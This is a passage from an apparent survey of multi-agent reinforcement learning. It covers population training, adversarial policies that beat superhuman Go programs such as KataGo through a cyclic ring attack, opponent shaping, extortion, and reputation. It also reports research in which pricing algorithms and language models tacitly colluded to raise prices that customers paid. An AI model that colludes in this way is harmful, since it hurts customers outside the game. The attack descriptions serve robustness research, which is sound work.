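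The policy-gradient methods did best and performed about equally well. Fictitious play and DeepNash's method matched them in a few cases, and the CFR version was never competitive. PSRO did poorly in most games. An exploitability of 1 means that the best opponent always wins. The median PSRO setting scored 0.99 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 1 in abrupt dark hex, and the best tenth of settings still scored as high as 0.79 in the first game and 0.75 in the second. In a separate check, magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 and 0.20 in the same two games. PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in ordinary dark hex, where the first player has a winning strategy that does not need to randomise.

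PPO may have looked weak in earlier studies because it was regularised too little. It worked best with an entropy bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, but popular software libraries use a default between 0 and 0.01. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Sokota, who co-wrote the comparison, adds that researchers had lacked the tools to evaluate these methods rigorously.

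The result is about learning with neural networks. CFR remains far better when the game is small enough to store a separate entry for every situation, which is impossible for Stratego. After 512 rounds, one version of CFR that stores these entries had an exploitability of 0.0004 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.001 in abrupt dark hex.

Rudolph and colleagues also caution against generalising too far. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only the original form of PSRO, which has dozens of newer variants. Ten million steps may also be too few for PSRO, which trains a new policy from scratch in each round, although giving each policy longer training within that budget did not help. Because they expected policy gradients to win, it would be useful for other researchers to tune the losing methods independently, and they released their code so that others can try.

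### When is a population unnecessary?

These results show that a designer can train an agent to superhuman play in some large games with hidden information without using a set of past opponents. They leave open whether such a set would have helped, because neither the Ataraxos nor the Generals.io project tested its final system with and without one.

AlphaStar suggests that regularisation may not be enough on its own. Its agents were penalised for moving away from human play, yet those trained only against the latest version forgot much more than those that also played old opponents. Perhaps a different penalty or a better schedule would have prevented the forgetting, or perhaps StarCraft II has more strategies than one learner can stay good at by playing itself. Nobody has run the comparison needed to tell which explanation is right.

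The convergence guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games, and the corridor shows what can go wrong in other games. Suppose both walkers want to raise *xy*, with the same step size of 0.1 and pull of 0.5. If *x* and *y* start out equal, both move 5% further from zero per step, and the walkers drift towards always choosing whichever side they slightly favoured at the start. A pull stronger than 1 would stop the drift, but only by keeping both walkers choosing at random, with an average score of zero. Regularisation therefore does not make two separate runs choose the same side. Ataraxos's techniques also produced record scores in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but in games where all the players used the same trained policy.

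Even in zero-sum games, beating people is weak evidence of low exploitability, because a match tests an agent against one person with limited time to practise. Niemeijer had 20 games in which to find a weakness in Ataraxos, whereas a program trained to find one could play millions.

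## Why strong agents lose to unusual opponents

To find a trained agent's weaknesses, researchers freeze the agent, called the *victim*, and train an opponent only to beat it. They have done this with simulated robots and Go programs. An opponent that wins by provoking mistakes rather than by playing well in general is called an *adversarial policy*.

### Three measures of strength

A designer can judge an agent by its average win rate against a range of ordinary opponents, its record against the best known players, or its exploitability, which measures how poorly it does against the opponent best able to beat it.

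Self-play usually improves the average win rate and the record against top players, because good opponents tend to create the same situations as the agent's own copies. But exploitability can stay high. Suppose an agent misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one of every 100,000 self-play games, and loses every game in which it comes up. Fixing the mistake would raise its win rate in self-play by at most 0.001 percentage points, so self-play provides almost no training signal for fixing it. An opponent that can steer every game into such a position will win every time.

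Some mistakes don't hurt an agent's results during training. If a Go program can't detect that a group of stones is in danger, the copy it plays against can't either and won't attack the group.

### Simulated wrestling and kicking

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained for contests between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In another, a kicker shoots at a goalkeeper, and in a third, two sumo wrestlers each try to stay standing longer. The agents could sense the positions of their opponent's joints. They had practised for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, so they had faced more varied opponents than in plain self-play.

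The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long as the agents they faced, and received a reward only at the end of each game. In the running game, the ordinary blocker won 47% of the time and the adversary won 86%, although it never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical start of the game.

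| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate when the runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but almost never lost to the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning because its posture affected the runner's network, not because it got in the way.

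To test whether any strange opponent would have had this effect, the researchers also used opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These won less than 1% of games in running and sumo, so the adversaries there must have found particular behaviour that caused mistakes. In the kicking game, the random and limp opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone may explain more of the result.

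The attack was also less reliable when the adversary had to stay upright. In sumo, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than the best ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversary, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the retrained runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. A runner retrained against both opponents kept much more of this ability, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, compared with 48% before retraining. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. Unlike the first adversary, the new ones got in the runner's way, by lying where it would trip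 over them.

### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger agent might not have these weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns and searches in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits.

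They trained the adversary as follows:

1. Freeze KataGo and give the adversary a network with random weights.
2. Play the two against each other, and train the adversary only on its own moves.
3. During the adversary's tree search, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, replace KataGo with a later version or give it more search.

Step 3 requires being able to run KataGo's network, but not to see its weights. Step 4 is needed because a network with random weights would lose almost every game to full-strength KataGo.

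#### The passing trick

A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass too early. It left a few stones in areas that KataGo appeared to control. Under the computer Go rules that KataGo had trained with, those areas did not count as its territory, so KataGo lost when it passed. The adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

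Because this could look like a technicality, the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained a new one against the modified program.

#### The cyclic attack

The second adversary found a weakness in ordinary play. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, surrounds the ring from outside, and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

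The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the extra passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two results have standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points, but the adversary clearly still won most games. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

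If two players both play an equilibrium strategy, take each colour equally often and cannot draw, each wins half the games on average. On that basis, a 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits means its exploitability at that setting was at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

More search helped KataGo. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to save a game it had lost at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a correct move first in eight of them. But adversaries trained against more search also set deeper traps, and the average number of moves between the decisive mistake and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4.

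Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, yet it was still a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so even a superhuman program can be part of a rock-paper-scissors cycle. This fits poorly with the spinning-top picture of games, in which cycles become rare at the highest skill levels.

#### A human player and other programs

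Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on an online Go server at the time. Pelrine even beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

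The adversary itself transferred less well. Without retraining, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. Even these few wins are notable, because top humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its opponents'. People have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, so the programs share the general weakness, even if the best way to exploit it differs.

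### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games in which the program used 4,096 visits.

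Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained new adversaries against each one, because a defence that resists an old attack may still fail against a new one.

| Defence | Opponent | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Further-trained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
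| Added positions, KataGo of May 2024 | Further-trained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of network | Further-trained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

#### Practising known attacks

KataGo's developers kept adding positions as people found new versions of the attack. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used a larger, longer ring than the original. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

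#### Repeated attack and defence

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each defence round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play.

The final program could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but it could not reliably beat the one trained against it afterwards. The separately trained adversary in the table used less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat. But that adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks much harder.

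KataGo quickly learned to resist any particular adversary, so the defence rounds took little computation. Finding new adversaries took 18 times as much, and all of them used some form of cyclic attack. People find the variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's network did not generalise smoothly from one to the next.

#### Changing the network

KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which builds a representation of the board by combining information from neighbouring points. One of its developers suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

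The new program's estimated strength at 32,768 visits was roughly top-human level, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost to the cyclic attack. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits.

### Nim and the parity rule

A self-play agent can also fail because its network does not learn the rule that decides the game. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) studied this in Nim, where two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an *impartial* game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any position. The study has since appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* (Queen Mary University of London, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, 2026).

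Nim has a simple solution. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even.

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
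| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The counts for eights and ones are odd. Taking the whole heap of 9 changes the counts to 0, 2, 2 and 4, so it is a winning move.

The *parity* of a number is whether it is odd or even, and it is hard for neural networks to learn. If one digit in a long random list of 0s and 1s is hidden, the other digits give no clue to whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so partial knowledge of a parity rule may be no better than guessing. In Go, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead, so a network can improve by learning one useful pattern at a time.

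#### Winning from the start and playing well everywhere

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They distinguish a *champion*, which can win from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. Because Nim is solved, they could measure how often the network correctly classified positions as winning or losing.

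| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the network also chose moves almost at random. Its Elo rating against its own earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

Even with five heaps, the program was not an expert. From the starting position, it gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the program gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The tree search relied on the network to suggest moves, and it tried the winning move only once in 65,536 simulations.

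#### Is parity really to blame?

The researchers ran two further experiments with five heaps. In the first, they replaced the network with tables that stored a separate entry for every position. The tables reached about 80% accuracy and were roughly twice as good as the network at choosing moves, but they were no better at telling winning positions from losing ones.

In the second, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds. This shows that the training program worked, but the new game is also much easier in other ways, so the result does not show that parity is what makes Nim hard to learn. Zhou and Riis also acknowledge that their network treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, although it doesn't matter in Nim, and that they did not try every reasonable design.

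### Which explanation fits?

KataGo's weakness comes partly from positions it rarely saw in self-play. Training on a small number of games that started from cyclic positions, where stones form a ring, was enough to stop the original adversary. But later networks that had trained on many such positions still lost to new variations, so practice on some examples did not teach them a general rule for judging rings.

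That could be a problem with the network. The vision transformer's losses show that convolution is not the only cause, but the two kinds of network may share a more general difficulty. Researchers could test this by training a new network on a large, varied set of correctly labeled cyclic positions, then testing it on kinds of ring left out of training. If it did well, the network could represent the rule and self-play had failed to supply the right examples. If it did badly, the network or the way it learns would be the more likely cause.

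The same test would be easy to run in Nim, where every label can be calculated. Calculating them would also remove the wrong labels that self-play produces when a player in a winning position makes a mistake and loses. Zhou and Riis found earlier that a modest share of wrong labels could make a network's predictions of parity no better than guessing.

Another plausible cause is too little variety among training opponents. Past versions of an agent alone may not provide enough, because the simulated robots trained against their own past versions and still had serious weaknesses. The nine rounds of attack and defence added new opponents, but these all came from one line of adversaries with similar strategies. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible remedy.

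To test fairly whether varied opponents make a Go program harder to exploit, researchers could train the same network twice with equal computation, once by self-play and once against a varied population. They would then train several new adversaries against each program, again with equal computation. If the population-trained program were much harder to beat, that would be good evidence that variety helps. AlphaStar's league exploiters were designed to provide such variety, but the StarCraft II results do not show whether they would help a Go program.

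### Do such opponents matter in practice?

A reasonable objection is that adversarial policies are rare and lose to ordinary players. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. The weaknesses matter little to someone who wants a strong practice partner or help analysing ordinary games, and average strength is the better measure for those uses.

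Average performance is a poor measure when an opponent has something to gain and time to search for a weakness. The opponent doesn't need to play well against anyone else, and it doesn't need to be common, because one person who finds a successful attack can teach it to others. Keeping a program private doesn't guarantee safety either. Pelrine used an attack developed against KataGo to beat Leela Zero, and an attacker could likewise practise on a public program before trying the method on a private one.

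## Learning to cooperate when interests partly conflict

Training can fail in another way in mixed-motive games. Each learner plays well against the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Researchers call a game with this property a *social dilemma*.

### Why independent learners defect

The simplest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. This version uses points instead of years in prison, and the table shows one player's score.

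| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 point more if the other player defects. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, the average gain from defecting is 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. The slope of a player's score with respect to its own probability of cooperating is therefore −(1 + *q*). This is negative for every *q*, so every update makes the player less likely to cooperate.

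Suppose two learners start by cooperating half the time and take steps of size 0.1. Their probability of cooperating falls from 50% to 35%, 21.5%, 9% and then zero, and their average score falls from 2.25 to 1. More training would not help, because mutual defection is an equilibrium.

### Why repetition is not enough

If the same players meet many times, they can reward and punish each other. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose each round counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ = 0.96. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates averages 3 points per round. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a weighted average of 1.16. A player who alternates, starting with defection, averages 2.55. With these payoffs, always cooperating is a best response to tit-for-tat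 whenever γ is at least 2/3.

Repeating the game adds good equilibria, but always defecting is still an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) cites the folk theorem, a game theory result implying that the endlessly repeated game has infinitely many equilibria.

Independent learners usually end up defecting against each other because of how they start. An untrained co-player's moves hardly depend on earlier rounds, so defecting against it brings an immediate gain and no later punishment. An independent learner also has no reason to reciprocate yet, because reciprocating helps by changing what the co-player learns, and the learner treats the co-player as fixed. In 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that such learners averaged −1.98 per round, where mutual cooperation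 gives −1 and mutual defection −2.

#### Dilemmas that unfold over many moves

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates or defects by choosing a single action. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games in which cooperating or defecting takes a sequence of moves. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught.

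Independent learners fired the beam more often in Gathering when apples were scarce, and hunted together more often in Wolfpack when the reward for a joint capture was larger. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering, where attacking the other player is the harder skill to learn, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where the harder skill is coordinating the hunt. Learners' behaviour therefore depends on how difficult each skill is to learn, as well as on the payoffs.

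### Shaping how the other player learns

An ordinary learner improves its score against the co-player's current policy. Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a rule that instead improves the agent's score against the policy the co-player will have after its next update. LOLA is the best-known form of *opponent shaping*, which means acting to influence how a co-player learns or adapts.

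Let θ¹ and θ² be the settings of the two players' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected scores. LOLA's update for player 1 is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V².

- δ∇₁V¹ is the ordinary update, with step size δ.
- ∇₂V¹ measures how player 1's score changes when player 2's policy changes.
- ∇₁∇₂V² measures how a change in player 1's policy alters the direction in which player 2 learns.
- η is the learning rate that player 1 assumes player 2 has.

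A calculation with the payoffs above shows what the extra term does. Suppose the co-player cooperates half the time regardless of the past. The agent cooperates with probability *a* after the co-player cooperated and *b* after it defected, and both start at 0.5. If we ignore discounting and set η = 0.1, the two parts of the update push *a* and *b* in the following directions.

| | Ordinary term | Shaping term | Total |
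|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (after cooperation) | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| *b* (after defection) | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

Ordinary learning lowers both probabilities. The shaping term raises *a* because rewarding cooperation leads the co-player to cooperate more, which benefits the agent. It lowers *b* because forgiving defection leads the co-player to cooperate less, which hurts the agent. Together, these two changes move the agent towards tit-for-tat.

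This works only if the agent can respond to past moves. In the one-shot game with these payoffs, the shaping term pushes the agent further towards defection, because defecting gains more against a more cooperative player.

#### What LOLA achieved

In the repeated game, pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and 81% of agents' policies matched tit-for-tat. In a separate comparison, an agent did better with LOLA, no matter which rule its co-player used.

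| | Against an ordinary learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner's score** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent's score** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

The researchers also tried the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. With LOLA, about 80% of the coins that agents took were their own colour when they could read the co-player's network weights, and about 60% when they had to estimate the co-player's policy from its moves.

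LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. *COLA* instead looks for update rules that are consistent with each other. *LOQA* (2024) describes another fix, stable opponent shaping, which blends LOLA with a look-ahead method that has stronger convergence guarantees.

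### Learning to shape over many games

LOLA looks only one update ahead. An agent that looks further ahead might accept a loss now if it teaches the co-player something that benefits the agent later. *Model-free opponent shaping* (M-FOS) takes this longer view by treating a series of matches as one game. Each action in this game is the choice of a policy for the next match, and the co-player learns between matches. M-FOS maximises its total reward over the series. A later method, SHAPER, uses a network that retains information from earlier matches. Neither method needs a formula for how the co-player learns.

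Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, compared these methods in tournaments. With the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs, M-FOS averaged 3.88 points per round against an ordinary learner, which got 1.08. But when M-FOS played SHAPER, they averaged only 1.42 and 1.35, not much above the 1 point each would get from mutual defection. They did even worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and both lose if neither swerves. Both would have scored 3 by swerving, but they averaged 0.06 and 0.26. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two methods had mainly learned to exploit, because they had trained only against ordinary learners.

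Their own method, DUOS, learns an update rule and spent 40% of its initial training with copies of itself. By the end of a series of prisoner's dilemma matches, an ordinary learner cooperated with DUOS in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds, and pairs from separate training runs behaved similarly. When the researchers had DUOS play its final policy from the first match onwards, the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. The ordinary learner's high rate of cooperation must therefore have resulted from the way DUOS's policy changed over the series.

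In the Coin Game, however, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning. Other versions of shaping also have trouble in richer games. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that influences a co-player's beliefs instead of its weights. The method could improve behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games, but in more complex games with hidden roles it was sensitive to how accurately the agent estimated future rewards and to the scale of its updates.

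#### Can other researchers reproduce these results?

Before their tournaments, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Reproduced, with an average of −1.04 compared with the published −1.06 |
| M-FOS | Reproduced |
| SHAPER | Slightly short, at 2.97 compared with a target of 3.15 |
| LOQA | One of three runs succeeded with the paper's settings, none of three with the released code's |
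| Advantage Alignment | None of six runs succeeded |

The researchers were promoting a competing method, but they recorded the pass marks before running these tests. Advantage Alignment had no released code for this experiment, so its failure may be due to their reconstruction of the method. Even so, some of the newer methods look harder to reproduce than LOLA.

### Cooperation through adaptation within a game

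These methods all need special mechanisms for shaping. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce cooperation if agents train with varied enough co-players.

The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point per round and mutual defection gave 0. If only one player defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. Each agent used a small network with a memory of the whole game. The agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of co-player it faced.

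The researchers tested A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and *predictive policy improvement* (PPI), which learns to predict the rest of the game and favours actions that lead to higher predicted scores. Agents in the mixed pool converged to cooperation under both methods, in results averaged over ten random seeds.

They also removed one ingredient at a time:

- Without the fixed strategies, agents ended up defecting.
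- With a label saying whether the co-player was a learner, and the exact probabilities if it was a fixed strategy, agents also ended up defecting.

The second result is more surprising because extra information made the outcome worse. A likely reason is that an agent told which kind of co-player it faces does not need to work out how that co-player behaves. It can learn one policy for fixed strategies and another for learners, and the policy for learners then develops as if the fixed strategies were not there.

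The first test is harder to interpret for PPI than for A2C. PPI agents normally began by learning from recorded games between fixed strategies, and Weis and colleagues replaced these with games of random moves, so they changed two things at once. A2C agents had no such preparation.

#### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the result by a chain of events that begins with extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relationship between the two scores. For example, with the 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs, a player can cooperate with these probabilities:

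- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after only the other player cooperated less than it did, that is, after cooperating alone
- 7/26 after defecting alone
- 0 after both defected.

The extorter's gain above 1 point per round is always three times the other player's. The other player does best by cooperating every time, which gives it 1.91 points per round and the extorter 3.73. An agent that adapts to its co-player will therefore learn to give in to the extorter.

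If both players use this strategy, each one's gain must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both gains are zero, so they end up with 1 point each. Extortion works against a player who adapts, but not against another fixed extorter. In the proposed route to cooperation, two extorters keep learning, and each pushes the other to cooperate more.

The researchers tested the links separately:

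1. **Varied co-players teach adaptation.** An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise a new one during the game and move towards the best response. This worked with both learning methods.
2. **Adaptation invites extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent got about 0.9 points per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. The PPI agent took the larger share but still earned less than the 1 point that mutual cooperation would have given it. The A2C agent's play was irregular, and the researchers think it found a complex adversarial strategy, perhaps more like the attacks on KataGo than Press and Dyson's extortion.
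3. **Mutual extortion leads to cooperation.** They then trained two extorters against each other. PPI agents became cooperative. A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed.
4. **The same thing happens in the mixed pool.** Partway through training, agents started each game by trying to extort each other, and cooperation then rose during the game.

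The third link is the weakest. A2C agents cooperated in the full pool, but they did not cooperate reliably when two extorters trained only with each other. Regular games against fixed strategies may therefore help keep cooperation stable.

#### How far the result has been tested

The closest independent check is of an earlier method. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues reported that agents trained in a mixed group, also without identity labels, extorted ordinary learners and cooperated with one another. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method and reproduced the extortion of ordinary learners, but not the mixed-group result, where their version scored 0.035 against a pass mark of 0.5. They had no released code to work from, so the fault could lie in their version. They cite the newer experiment by Weis and colleagues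 but did not try to repeat it.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large language models, which also adapt to the text they are given, but their experiments cover only small networks in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. A useful next test would be a game like the Coin Game, where an agent must infer from many moves whether its co-player is cooperating.

### Reputation in larger groups

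In a large group, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice, so it can't rely on direct reciprocity. People often use reputation instead. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Song, Huang and colleagues trained agents to develop their own reputation system, called COOPER.

In the game, an agent can give up 0.3 points so that its partner gains 0.5. If both do this, each gains 0.2, but either agent would do better by keeping its points. Each agent keeps a rating between −1 and 1 for every other agent, and combines its neighbours' ratings with its own experience to decide whether to cooperate. It learns both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings, using only the rewards from the game.

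Cooperation fell sharply as the group grew.

| Agents | Share of choices that were cooperative | Average number of links between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 1.5–1.7 |
| 30 | 40% | 2.4–2.6 |
| 60 | 34% | 2.9–3.1 |

Song and colleagues lengthened the games so that each pair still met about five times. They suspect that cooperation fell because ratings took longer to spread through the larger networks. But all three groups had the same number of training steps, so the larger groups may just have needed more training.

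Cooperation was fragile even with ten agents. It dropped from 73% to 47% when agents could misreport their ratings. Starting every agent with the best possible rating instead of a neutral one lowered it to 38%, perhaps because ratings could then only fall.

The agents also rated their partners differently from the way people do. In a fully connected group, an agent lowered its rating of a partner after cooperating with that partner and raised it after defecting. Two such agents cooperate in one round, defect in the next, and so on, averaging 0.1 points per round.

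The simplified two-player version that Song and colleagues give does not support their claim that this policy is an equilibrium. In that version, an agent's next choice depends only on its own last move. A partner that always defects therefore receives 0.5 points every second round, an average of 0.25 per round, which is more than it would get by following the norm. The researchers checked only what happens if a player deviates once.

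### Testing with unfamiliar co-players

A group that cooperates in training may have learned habits that work only within that group. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces Melting Pot, a set of tests for this. Researchers train agents in a game in any way they like. Melting Pot then places those agents among "background" agents they did not encounter in training and counts only the rewards of the agents under test.

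In the game Clean Up, apples grow only if some players spend time cleaning a polluted river. The agents being tested may join a group that already cleans, or they may be the majority and receive visitors who never clean. An agent that always cleans can do well in its own group, but those visitors can take advantage of it. An agent that never cleans can do well only as long as others clean.

The first version had more than 80 such tests, which revealed weaknesses in standard learning methods that were not apparent from their training scores. The results still depend on which background agents the designers chose, so an agent that scores well with those might still do badly with other unfamiliar agents.

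### When cooperation harms outsiders

The players' scores leave out the game's effects on anyone else. Suppose the two players in the first table are shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The shops' combined score is highest when both cooperate, but their customers pay higher prices.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave simulated firms a simple learning program that kept a table of how profitable each price had been, given the prices in the previous period. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude. The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% for ordinary competition to 100% for a perfect cartel.

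Profits reached about 85% on this scale with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four, so collusion also became harder in larger groups but did not disappear. To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price once. Its rival cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then resume cooperating, much as tit-for-tat does. This is awkward for competition law, which generally prohibits agreements between firms, not high prices in themselves.

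One objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, far longer than a real firm could spend experimenting with its prices. Language models may not need that practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in a similar simulated market. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of those instructions raised prices further. The customers in these simulations follow a fixed formula, so the results do not show how much real customers would overpay.

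## Why agents trained with themselves fail with strangers

Agents can fail to cooperate even when none of them would gain by defecting. In common-payoff games like the corridor, agents from separate training runs can work well with copies of themselves but badly with each other.

### Which equilibria can be mixed

Suppose two separate training runs each reach equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with value *v*, and the first player's policy from one run then plays the second player's policy from the other. By the minimax theorem, the first policy averages at least *v* and the second holds it to at most *v*, so the first player scores exactly *v* on average. Equilibrium policies in these games are therefore *interchangeable*, a result that Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, attribute to John Nash.

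The corridor game has no such guarantee, because a walker's score depends on which side its partner takes.

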